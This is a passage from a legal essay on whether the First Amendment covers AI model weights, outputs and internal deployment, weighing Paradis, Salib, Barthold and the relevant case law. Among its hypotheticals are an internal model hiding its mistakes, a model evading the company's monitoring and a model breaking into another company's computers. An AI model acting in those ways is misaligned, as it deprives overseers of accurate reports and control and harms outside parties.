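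Developers also decide which texts to include and how much each should count. Paradis compares this to editing and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Paradis argues that if both the texts and their selection are speech, the resulting weights deserve the same protection. A law aimed at a language model's size, composition or design would then face strict scrutiny. The argument does not extend to models of protein folding or the game of Go, and Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

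Paradis was answering *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024), which had appeared the month before. The three law professors argue that weights almost never express what any person thinks. An automated process sets the numbers, and no human can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. To decide whether conduct is expressive, the Supreme Court has asked whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether viewers were likely to understand it. Salib and colleagues think weights fail both tests.

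In the earlier article, Rozenshtein argued that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Someone who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at its list of weights. Seismograph readings are just as hard to interpret by eye, and may deserve protection as scientific data. Rozenshtein distinguishes the two because people use weights mostly to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

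Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might distribute weights to protest AI regulation, and a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. A company that keeps its weights secret can't rely on the protest exception, but the exception for users might help its employees if a rule cut them off from the model altogether.

Paradis replies that people cannot read most electronic speech in its raw form. A song on a CD is speech, even though nobody can hear it by looking at the disc's etched surface. Speech also doesn't have to convey a definite idea, since the First Amendment protects music as well as lyrics. And the choice of training data can give a model a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

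This is a fairly good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights, but a weaker one to the objection that nobody wrote them. A CD holds a particular recording that a musician made, and every player reproduces it. Weights do not usually hold a particular text in that way, and a model's output depends heavily on the prompt. Paradis accepts that a model is much further removed from its source material than a compressed file is.

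The comparison with editing is stronger, but it depends on what the developer was selecting. A company that selects political writing to give a chatbot a certain outlook resembles an editor, while one that selects programming exercises so that an internal agent will write fewer bugs is more like an engineer choosing materials. Internal models also generate training text for later models, so a company cannot assume that all its training data was somebody's speech.

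In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude almost the opposite of Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which Mark and Scher compare to object code. They add that a company's proprietary algorithms raise different concerns from an academic's research.

The comparison with object code is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the judges gave no opinion on it. The Second Circuit was willing to treat object code as speech between programmers. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents the analysis as a starting point, partly because the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise.

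Paradis disagrees with Mark and Scher partly because they are thinking about different uses of the same algorithm. Paradis has in mind an algorithm that tells a machine what to do, while Mark and Scher mean a text that one engineer shows another. Under the Third Circuit's approach, both could be right. A rule against explaining a new training method to a colleague would restrict speech, but a rule against running that method on more than a certain number of chips probably would not, even if the code were identical.

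More recent writers have not settled the matter. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that weights are mainly functional and that even distributing them is conduct rather than speech. Vagle considers the question open, and advised in October 2026 that any licensing scheme include free speech safeguards in case weights turn out to be speech.

A company has a stronger free speech claim over the documents that set out the values it wants a model to have, because people write them in ordinary language that others can read and disagree with. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of these documents raises First Amendment problems. But a state could require human approval for training runs, or limit who may copy the weights, without telling a company what values to write down.

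### Weights that stay on the company's servers

The software cases all involved people who wanted to give their code to others. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish theirs, Corley had posted his program online, Defense Distributed offered files for download, and the defendants in *Vartuli* sold their software to customers. None of these courts had to decide whether keeping a program on a computer or running it in private is speech.

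Some arguments for protecting AI models also depend on public access. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that export controls on language models would deprive the public of tools needed for free expression. A company that refuses to release a model already withholds it from the public, so it could hardly make the same argument against a rule on internal use.

A developer might compare stored weights to a diary. The government could not ban diaries just because nobody else reads them, and Paradis's argument covers the creation of speech as well as its distribution. But a diary contains what its author wrote, so the comparison works only if weights are speech to begin with. *Moody* also concerned companies that presented their selections to an audience. A developer that plans to launch a model in a few months could say that it is still editing something for publication,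 as a newspaper does with a draft, but this argument would be harder to make for a model it never meant to release.

Running the weights is further from speech than storing them. When a model launches a training run by itself, one machine is sending commands to others, and under *Corley* a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. Involving an employee does not necessarily change this. An engineer who approves each of an internal agent's proposed commands without reading it is in much the same position as the customers in *Vartuli*, who followed the program's signals mechanically. The *Corley* court also said that a moment of human action, such as the click that starts a program, does not turn the program's function into speech. An engineer who reads the model's explanation of a bug and thinks about it has a stronger case, but that claim would be about the model's output.

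People inside a company can also use weights to communicate. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model produces its answers, and they might send a colleague part of the file to show what they found. *Corley* would give them some support, since it protected code as a way for programmers to learn from one another. They would still have to show that a rule interfered with this work, which a rule about who may launch a training run would not do.

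*O'Brien* helps to explain why privacy matters here. David O'Brien burned his draft card on the courthouse steps. If he had burned it alone in his kitchen, he could hardly have claimed to be communicating anything. A company running a model in a closed data centre is more like someone burning a draft card in private.

Even if a court found running a model partly expressive, a rule requiring human approval for training runs would probably survive intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*. The state's purpose would be to keep people in control of a powerful system, which is unrelated to suppressing a message, and the company could proceed once an employee approved. A complete ban on training runs would be harder to defend, as it would be under the EU Charter.

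Some rules may fall outside free speech review altogether under *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). Officials in New York State tried to close an adult bookshop's building for a year under a public nuisance law after an undercover deputy saw prostitution and other sexual activity there. The owners objected that this would stop them from selling books. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure and that the *O'Brien* test did not apply, because the sexual activity, unlike burning a draft card in protest, had no expressive element.

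Suppose an internal model breaks into another company's computers and the state orders its developer to stop running it. Staff may also have used the model to draft reports, just as customers bought books at the bookshop in *Arcara*. Under that case, the staff's use of the model would probably not make the order a restriction on speech, provided the break-in was the real reason for it.

However, the Court also said in *Arcara* that free speech review applies to a law that inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. It gave the example of *Minneapolis Star* (1983), where it had struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper because exemptions left a few large newspapers paying most of it. An AI company could argue that a law on language models singles out the makers of a tool for writing, and that a revenue threshold like California's singles out a few of the largest.

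Salib, who does not consider AI outputs protected speech, accepts that rules on tools for speech receive some First Amendment review, though it is less strict. But a newspaper uses ink and paper for little except printing, while a company may use an internal model to edit code, manage computers and build other models as well as to write. A rule on such a model therefore does not necessarily single out expression.

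### What *Chiles* offers the developer

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), on talk therapy, gives developers one useful argument. When Colorado argued that its ban mostly regulated conduct, the Court answered that judges must ask whether a law "regulates speech in the case at hand", even if it usually applies to conduct. It pointed to Paul Cohen, whom California charged with disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft. That kind of law usually applies to conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words.

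The Court also relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about a federal ban on giving terrorist groups "material support". The ban often applied to conduct, but the people who sued wanted to give training and expert advice, so the Court treated it as a restriction on their speech. The Court still upheld the ban after applying demanding scrutiny.

A developer could use this reasoning to challenge one application of a broad rule. If a state required official approval for every use of a powerful internal model, the developer might sue on behalf of a policy researcher who wanted the model to summarise arguments about AI regulation. The state could not defend itself merely by saying that most uses of the model involve running code. This argument would help the researcher much more than it would help a team whose model launches training runs. The developer would still need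 to show that the summary, or the researcher's request for it, was protected speech.

*Chiles* also describes laws that restrict speech only incidentally. Some target speech that is closely tied to a crime, such as an offer to sell contraband. Others restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. The Supreme Court's example was a ban on outdoor fires that happens to stop someone from burning a flag. Two years earlier, Salib and colleagues had similarly argued that a state could ban fires in a dry year even if this stopped protesters from burning effigies. A rule that no model may start a training run without human approval resembles the fire ban because it applies regardless of what the new model would output. A rule that required approval only for models trained on left-wing newspapers would be viewpoint discrimination, and *Chiles* would strongly support a developer's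 challenge to it.

The case offers much less support for the claim that running a model is speech, because it concerned the spoken word, which the Court called "perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech". If a state cannot turn speech into conduct by relabelling it, a company presumably should not be able to make operating a data centre count as speech by calling it editing.

Even a developer that won on this point might not get strict scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in *Chiles* that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have raised "a different and more difficult question". The Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when it saw no realistic danger that the government was suppressing ideas. Kagan was discussing health care, and only two justices took this view. But a special rule for internal models that can design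 pathogens might well be viewpoint-neutral, since it would depend on the subject matter a model can produce and would not favour either side of a debate.

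## Whether model outputs are anyone's speech

Much of a model's output looks more like speech than a file of weights does, since anyone can read an essay that a model has written. But a company that objects to a rule on outputs has to identify whose right the rule violates. Lawyers have proposed the model, its developer, the person who writes the prompt and the person who reads the answer, but they have mostly had public chatbots in mind.

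The model itself has the weakest claim. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, notes that law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think nothing in existing law rules out free speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI. The wording of the First Amendment supports their view a little, because it protects "speech" without mentioning speakers. Salib answers that the Constitution protects only the speech of humans within the legal reach of the United States, and that companies have rights only because people act through them. Kate Crawford (2026), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that courts have refused constitutional rights to animals partly because animals cannot bear legal duties, and a model can't either. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected a free speech claim made on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person.

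Even the best-known supporters of protection for AI output do not base it on rights held by the model. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) says of AI programs that "they have no self to express". *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) starts from a similar premise but goes much further, arguing that because a model intends nothing, its output is not speech at all, and so users have no right to receive it.

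### The developer as speaker

Volokh and colleagues compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters and sets newsroom procedures to produce reliable news, much as an AI company selects training data, writes algorithms and adjusts the model with human feedback to produce reliable answers. On this view, the answers are indirectly the company's speech, although nobody there wrote them.

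Volokh and colleagues have doubts about their own comparison. Companies do many things that influence what they say, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. A model also generates text that nobody at the company saw or expected. Volokh and colleagues think the claim is stronger when a small group carefully shapes a model to express its own views, but they call the general question hard and prefer to base their argument on users.

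Salib argues that a developer usually says nothing through a general-purpose model. A video game designer can put a personal story into a game, but developers build a chatbot to discuss almost anything, so most of its answers concern subjects they know nothing about, and some express opinions they would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak whenever their child does. The argument is the same when the developer is a company. Salib reads *Citizens United* as letting people keep their protection when they speak through a corporation, so the case has no effect when no person has spoken.

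In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) replies that people plainly see developers' opinions in what their models produce. In early 2024, Google's image generator briefly produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. The public blamed Google, which then changed the system. Barthold concludes that the pictures reflected editorial decisions. They did result from Google's choices, but they are weak evidence that Google was communicating, since the company doesn't seem to have wanted these pictures.

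Part of the disagreement is about how much a speaker must know. Two Stanford law graduates have proposed that people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it, a condition they call "speech certainty". Navaroli (2026), in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, explains that this condition would exclude a family of machine-learning systems, from spam filters to chatbots. Barthold offers the counterexample of Jackson Pollock, who did not know exactly where his paint would land. But Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, whereas a developer never sees most of what its model writes.

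### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the human choice

Barthold's editorial argument relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove, label or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. To guide those courts, a majority explained that a company is editing when it decides which posts to exclude from a feed and how to rank the others, much as a newspaper is when it chooses articles. In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of the company's own.

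Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. If managers decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, she wrote, an algorithm that finds those posts is carrying out a human choice. She also considered a case where owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and use a language model to determine which posts are hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had made an expressive choice in that case, but did not answer.

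A chatbot's developer can resemble either example. If the developer trains its chatbot never to endorse a candidate, it has made a choice that the chatbot carries out. A developer that trains a model to be helpful and leaves it to work out what to tell someone about a divorce is more like the owners who delegated the meaning of "hateful".

Judge Anne Conway relied on Barrett's opinion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged fourteen, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the developer, Character Technologies, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's words as speech so early in the case, because the company had not explained why words that a language model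 strings together are speech.

*Garcia* left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Conway declined to decide the question on an early motion, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed her order. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, says the court "punted". Crawford, who is more sympathetic to the ruling, cites it as an example of a court applying Barrett's approach. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory.

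The American Enterprise Institute also objects to Conway's use of Barrett. It points out that part of Barrett's concern was how algorithms handle other people's posts, while a chatbot produces its own dialogue. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games partly because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, though Salib would reply that a person wrote the game.

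Barthold's more basic objection is that judges should not require a human choice behind each output. Barthold thinks some judges have treated questions from a single justice, Barrett, as answers. Barthold also thinks the requirement conflicts with *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march but excluded a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. The Supreme Court held that the organisers did not lose protection by combining "multifarious voices" without editing what each one said. Barthold takes this to mean the parade would have been just as protected if the organisers had excluded nobody.

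Barthold adds that courts could not apply the requirement sensibly. If an editor prints an article on a gut feeling, as a favour to a friend or after tossing a coin, a judge would have to decide whether that choice was expressive enough. Barthold would ask only whether a human made a choice at some point in the process and whether the end product is expressive.

This is a good argument against measuring the quality of an editor's choices, but *Hurley* supports it less well than Barthold suggests. The marchers had their own messages, so whoever combined them was combining speech. A court would have to find speech in a chatbot's answers before treating them the same way, or treat them as a compilation of the human writing in the training data, but Salib's objection is that the answers are new.

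Courts have continued to use Barrett's opinion, mostly in social media cases. Barthold criticises a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision and a North Carolina ruling on TikTok for relying on it. Federal judges in California, who would probably hear any challenge to SB 53, must follow the Ninth Circuit.

In August 2026 one of those judges, Edward Davila, refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. Meta, YouTube and TikTok had argued that their feeds were expressive. Davila found that they had not yet shown this, and that a company's decision to rely on its algorithms' calculations "is not an expressive judgment" (quoted in Techdirt, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, 2026). He likened the feeds to a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's Mike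 Masnick attacked the ruling for building on questions that *Moody* had left open.

Developers train chatbots to follow some standards whatever the user wants, so the footnote in *Moody* does not fit chatbots very well. Davila's reasoning could be more of a problem for the developer of an internal coding agent. If the company mainly rewards the agent for code that passes tests, it has chosen a measure of success and left the rest to computation.

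### The person who writes the prompt

People also use models to say things themselves, such as by asking for a first draft, filling a gap in an essay or getting a summary of a subject before writing about it. Volokh and colleagues compare this to using a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public because the film can later inform others, even though a person who is filming is not yet speaking to anyone. The user of a model decides what to ask for, just as someone with a camera decides what to film.

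Some scholars treat a model's output as the user's speech. Salib attributes this view to the law professor Cass Sunstein and rejects it because people usually prompt a model to get something they did not already have. If you ask a friend a question, the friend's answer is not your speech. Salib would instead treat the model as a tool for speech, so rules on it would often face intermediate scrutiny or a weaker standard.

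A court's choice between these views would depend partly on the rule being challenged. If a state banned the use of AI to write about abortion, it would be regulating what people say, and calling the model a tool would hardly change that. A requirement to secure models against theft would affect writers only incidentally.

Crawford proposes borrowing from copyright law to decide when an output is the user's own speech. In the nineteenth century, a lithographer copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that a camera, not a person, had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and accessories. The US Copyright Office now asks how much a person contributed to a work and whether the result followed predictably from that contribution. It refused to register a picture for which Steven Thaler listed his AI system as the sole author,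 and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

Under Crawford's test, a journalist who drafts an article and uses AI to tighten the prose is speaking. An artist who generates hundreds of pictures and arranges a few of them can claim only the selection and arrangement as their own speech. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of agents to attack certain politicians, and leaves them to write and post thousands of messages, cannot claim those messages as their own speech. An engineer who gives an internal research agent a goal on Friday and reads the results on Monday is closer to the campaign worker than to the journalist.

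Copyright is an imperfect guide, though. It gives an author the exclusive right to a work, so the law has to identify the author. The First Amendment instead limits what the government may suppress, and it often protects things that nobody can own. For example, no one can copyright a bare fact, but a state generally could not forbid newspapers to print one. Similarly, Thaler may have a right to display the picture even if he has no copyright in it.

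### The person who reads the answer

Volokh and colleagues, like Barthold, consider the listener's claim the strongest. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in September 2026, Kate Ruane also said that the speech interests in AI output belong particularly to users. An advantage of the listener's claim is that it doesn't require proof of who, if anyone, was speaking.

The main precedent for protecting model outputs on the basis of listeners' rights is *Lamont*, the case about communist mail from abroad. Justice William Brennan noted in a concurrence that the senders were foreign governments, which might have had no First Amendment rights, but this did not matter because the people who wanted the mail had rights of their own. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because the information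 was valuable to customers. A person comparing drug prices may value a chatbot's answer even more than an advertisement.

Volokh and colleagues imagine a law banning AI output that criticises the government or discusses climate change. Such a law would keep people from hearing arguments relevant to their political decisions, and the absence of a human author does not seem to make that acceptable. Barthold adds that a state can violate readers' rights by pressuring a supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without regard to whether he knew what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read.

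Crawford objects that in all these cases a human being was ultimately trying to communicate. Enjoying whale song does not necessarily give people a constitutional right to hear it. One court has rejected the animal rights group PETA's argument that people have a right to listen to captive rhesus macaques. On Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison's account, people would have no right to receive a chatbot's output either, because there is no speech to receive.

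Dobson Santiago argues in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026) that a court should ask whether the output means something to its reader. The ruling about Blackie the cat denied rights to the cat but left open whether someone who wanted to hear Blackie had any. Santiago's test seems better than asking what the machine intended. A model's explanation of a tax form can inform a reader as well as an accountant's can, while a macaque's calls tell most people very little.

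Another objection is about who may sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs complained that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court refused to let people sue over the suppression of someone else's speech merely because they wanted to hear it. Crawford infers that someone challenging an AI law would need to show an interest in specific content. A daily user of a particular model could probably show this more easily than a member of the public who has never had access to it.

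Salib accepts that the Constitution protects readers' interests but disputes how strongly. Salib compares a chatbot's reader to an American listening to a foreigner abroad. The foreigner has no First Amendment rights and the American has some, so the government has more room to regulate than it would if both had full rights. If a state wanted to forbid models from giving instructions for making a dangerous virus, Salib fears that strict scrutiny would force legislators to write the ban so narrowly that it took effect too late. A more lenient test would let them act earlier, but with a greater risk of blocking legitimate research.

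A strong listener's claim could also threaten ordinary product safety law, since nearly every rule on a chatbot affects what somebody reads. Dobson Santiago would therefore limit the claim to ideas and information, excluding a system's functional design, such as a failure to check users' ages. Dobson Santiago admits that this distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. If a company builds one to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design defect is what the chatbot writes.

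Conway's order in *Garcia* illustrates the uncertainty. She allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reported, but the company had not yet persuaded her that the output was speech.

### Other rulings and pending cases

Courts have also dealt with AI output without settling whether it is speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an account of him embezzling money. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that the statement was not defamatory, that the host had not shown enough fault and that he could not recover damages. Because he was a public figure, he had to meet a demanding standard of fault that comes from the First Amendment. Dobson Santiago takes the use of this standard as a sign that the court treated the output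 much like a publisher's speech. The ruling gives that reading little support because it never addressed whether the output was speech.

A lawsuit over generated images may produce a clearer answer. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law banning AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nudes. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected expression and makes providers liable for images that users create. A federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited so long and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not rule on the First Amendment (eWeek, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). On 2 October, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

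Another case concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. All of these cases involve products available to people outside the company.

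### Which claims need an outside audience

The developer's claim to be an editor depends most on having an audience, so a court would have to extend *Moody* considerably to protect a company that trains a model only for its own engineers. The company would have a stronger claim if it used the model to draft something for publication, but the First Amendment would then protect the publication more than the model.

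Members of the public without access to the model would also fail if they brought a listener's claim, since they cannot lose output that the company already withholds. But an employee who reads a model's analysis might bring one, because a listener's claim does not depend on outsiders having access to the same material. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a man's right to watch obscene films alone at home, though Barthold concedes that the decision also rested on the privacy of the home, which an office lacks.

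The argument that a model is a tool for speech can apply even if the model has no outside audience, but only when the user is trying to say something to somebody. An engineer who uses an internal model to write an article about AI safety is in much the same position as a person filming the police, but the argument does not cover an engineer who uses the model to adjust the cooling in a data centre.

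Neither argument covers output that nobody reads and that leads to no further speech, such as a command to start a training run. Barthold himself accepts that states can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use.

Text that one model writes to train another is a slightly harder case, because it may consist of ordinary sentences. Under Barthold's test, a human choice somewhere in the process might be enough to protect it. A court would then have to hold that the First Amendment covers text that no person wrote or will read.

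## Communication that never leaves the company

The Supreme Court's free speech decisions protect private conversation and private reading. They therefore do not support a state that wanted to argue, in defense of regulating an internal model, that free speech law has little to protect when the public receives nothing. Some justices, however, have given less weight to business information that goes to only a few people. All of these decisions also involved people who wanted to tell each other something or to read something, while a company's models often exchange data with no person at either end.

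### Private conversation and private reading

Bessie Givhan taught English at a junior high school in Mississippi. She complained privately to her principal about district practices she considered racially discriminatory, and the district dismissed her in 1971, later citing her "petty and unreasonable demands". A federal appeals court ruled against her because she had complained in private. In *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that public employees do not give up their freedom of speech by speaking to their employer privately. It sent the case back because the district might have dismissed her even if she had not complained.

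Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells her manager that an internal model has been hiding its mistakes. If a state made it illegal for her to say this, the state could not defend the law by arguing that only one person heard her. Because the company is a private employer, it could still punish her without violating the First Amendment, though a whistleblower law might prohibit that.

*Givhan* gives less guidance on other internal messages. The government was the employer, so the courts had to weigh a teacher's interest in discussing matters of public concern against the district's interest in running its schools. The justices added that the manner, time and place of a private confrontation can disrupt an office, as can its content. The teacher was also expressing her own views, so the Court had no reason to consider a message without a human author.

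*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) concerned private reading and viewing. Federal and state agents were searching Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking when they found three reels of obscene film in a desk drawer. They watched the films and arrested him. Georgia argued that such films might lead people to commit sexual crimes. The Supreme Court replied that a state could no more ban them for that reason than ban chemistry books because readers might make their own liquor.

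The comparison with chemistry books could help an AI company, because many fears about internal models concern what somebody might do with information. But the Court limited its holding to "mere possession by the individual in the privacy of his own home". In *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973) it refused to extend the protection to a cinema for consenting adults, and the case for treating a data centre like a private home is even weaker. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let a state punish a man for keeping child pornography even at home.

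Stanley needed the connection to the home because the First Amendment does not protect obscene films elsewhere. A researcher who reads an explanation of a failed training run is not reading anything obscene, so that connection matters less to the company's case. She could rely on the general right to receive information, which the Court had already recognised in cases about leaflets delivered door to door and communist mail from abroad.

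*Stanley* may not protect the possession of dangerous material. In a footnote, the Court said its decision did not affect laws against possessing drugs, firearms or stolen goods. It gave no opinion on laws against keeping documents that could be used to injure the United States, but said there might be "compelling reasons" for such laws. A state that made it a crime to store a model's detailed instructions for producing a pathogen could cite this footnote whether the files were in an office or a house.

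### Business information for a small audience

In 1976 the credit-reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet mistakenly told five subscribers that a building contractor, Greenmoss Builders, had filed for bankruptcy. A seventeen-year-old student whom the agency paid to read bankruptcy filings had confused the firm with one of its former employees. A Vermont jury awarded the firm $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The agency argued that the First Amendment barred presumed and punitive damages unless it had known the report was false or had recklessly disregarded the truth.

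In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for the contractor. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three justices, reasoned that the report was of no public concern and served only the agency and "its specific business audience". The subscribers had also agreed not to pass the report on, so Powell thought damages would do little harm to the free flow of commercial information. The other two justices in the majority did not rely on the size of the audience.

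In the article *Private Defamation*, written a few months later, Goodale called this "a customized information case" and doubted that it would apply to other situations. An internal model's answers to a researcher are about as customised as information can be. If the model generates a report that some chips are overheating, a state could cite Powell's opinion to argue that the report deserves less protection than a newspaper article. The argument would be weaker for a report that another model had learned to evade the company's monitoring, because that is a matter of public concern even if only three people know about it.

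The decision also dealt with compensation for a false statement that had hurt someone, so it does not establish how far a state may stop employees from reading accurate information. Powell's opinion gave the credit report less protection, but still some, since the Supreme Court later cited the opinion as authority that a credit report is speech.

Defamation law in some states seems even less favourable to internal communication. Someone who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant "published" the statement, meaning communicated it to another person. Courts in Georgia, for example, generally find no publication when one employee sends a message to another who has a business reason to receive it. The usual explanation is that the company is only communicating with itself. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, instead treats the message as published.

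Georgia's rule is about when a statement harms a reputation, and it protects companies from being sued over internal messages. A state might borrow Georgia's explanation to argue that a company talking to itself has no listener, but it would be odd to use the rule to make those messages easier to restrict. The rule also treats a company and its staff as one person, while an individual employee can have a First Amendment claim as a listener.

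### Data that a company uses itself

A company might instead argue that information is speech regardless of who holds it. Its best authority would be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies record which doctors prescribe which drugs, and many sold these records to data companies. The data companies used them to write reports for drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives tailored their pitches to each doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling or disclosing the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

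Vermont argued that it was regulating conduct. A federal appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire on that basis, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* explains. That court had compared the records to a commodity such as beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech".

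Kennedy did not rest the decision on that sentence, though a developer could quote it in defence of almost anything an internal model produces. He saw "a strong argument" that the records were speech, but decided the case on the assumption that they were a mere commodity. The law failed because researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could use the records, while sales representatives, whose message the legislature disliked, could not. Kennedy compared it to a law forbidding trade magazines to buy ink. He also accepted that states may regulate commerce and conduct even when this incidentally burdens speech, and suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in narrow circumstances.

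*Sorrell* would therefore help a developer challenge a state law that let companies use internal models for anything except writing arguments against AI regulation. It would help much less against a rule about who may start a training run.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. He pointed out that Vermont's law only denied companies data that would have improved their sales messages, without forbidding anyone to say anything. Breyer feared that if judges applied heightened scrutiny to every business regulation that made companies' messages less effective, they would take over decisions that belong to legislatures, as courts did in the early twentieth century when they struck down many economic laws. Internal models make this worry more serious, because a company that runs one could describe most of its operations as creating information.

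The records in *Sorrell* passed from one business to another and influenced what salespeople told doctors. The Tenth Circuit's *U.S. West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999) concerned a telephone company that wanted to use data it already had. Telephone companies have records of whom their customers call, when and from where. In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required them to get a customer's express consent before using these records to market a different type of service, such as a mobile plan for someone who had only a landline. U.S. West wanted to assume consent unless the customer objected.

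The FCC argued that the company could still tell its customers whatever it liked. Two of the three judges disagreed, writing, "Effective speech has two components: a speaker and an audience." In their view, a rule that stops a company from aiming a message at chosen customers restricts speech even if the company can still address everyone. They applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and threw out the order. They found that the FCC had only speculated about how companies might misuse the data and had not adequately considered letting customers opt out.

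U.S. West also complained that the order kept its own divisions and employees from sharing customer records with each other. This is the part of the dispute most relevant to internal deployment. In a footnote, the majority did not decide whether a burden on internal business communications raises a First Amendment issue, or whether U.S. West was entitled to raise one. It said only that these communications counted as commercial speech, because their sole purpose was to help sell services to customers. The ruling therefore protected messages to customers but did not establish a right to use data inside a company.

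Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. Congress had already required the customer's approval, and U.S. West had not challenged the statute. The FCC had only chosen how companies should obtain that approval, which in Briscoe's view affected "nonexpressive activity". She cited *Arcara*, the case about closing a bookshop. A state could use similar reasoning to defend a rule on how a company must approve a training run, although Briscoe's argument depended partly on U.S. West's failure to challenge the statute.

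The full Tenth Circuit left the ruling in place by six votes to five, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Gregson, 2000, *Supreme Court declines to review privacy rules*). The justices did not endorse the ruling by declining, and courts in California and New York do not have to follow it.

The footnote in *U.S. West* might even help a state, because the judges classified the internal messages by their purpose. They treated messages as commercial speech if employees shared the data only to sell something. A state could argue by analogy that when two models exchange data only to set up a training run, the exchange is part of operating a machine. Both this argument and a reading of the case as protection for internal data would go well beyond anything the judges decided.

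### Four outputs from one model

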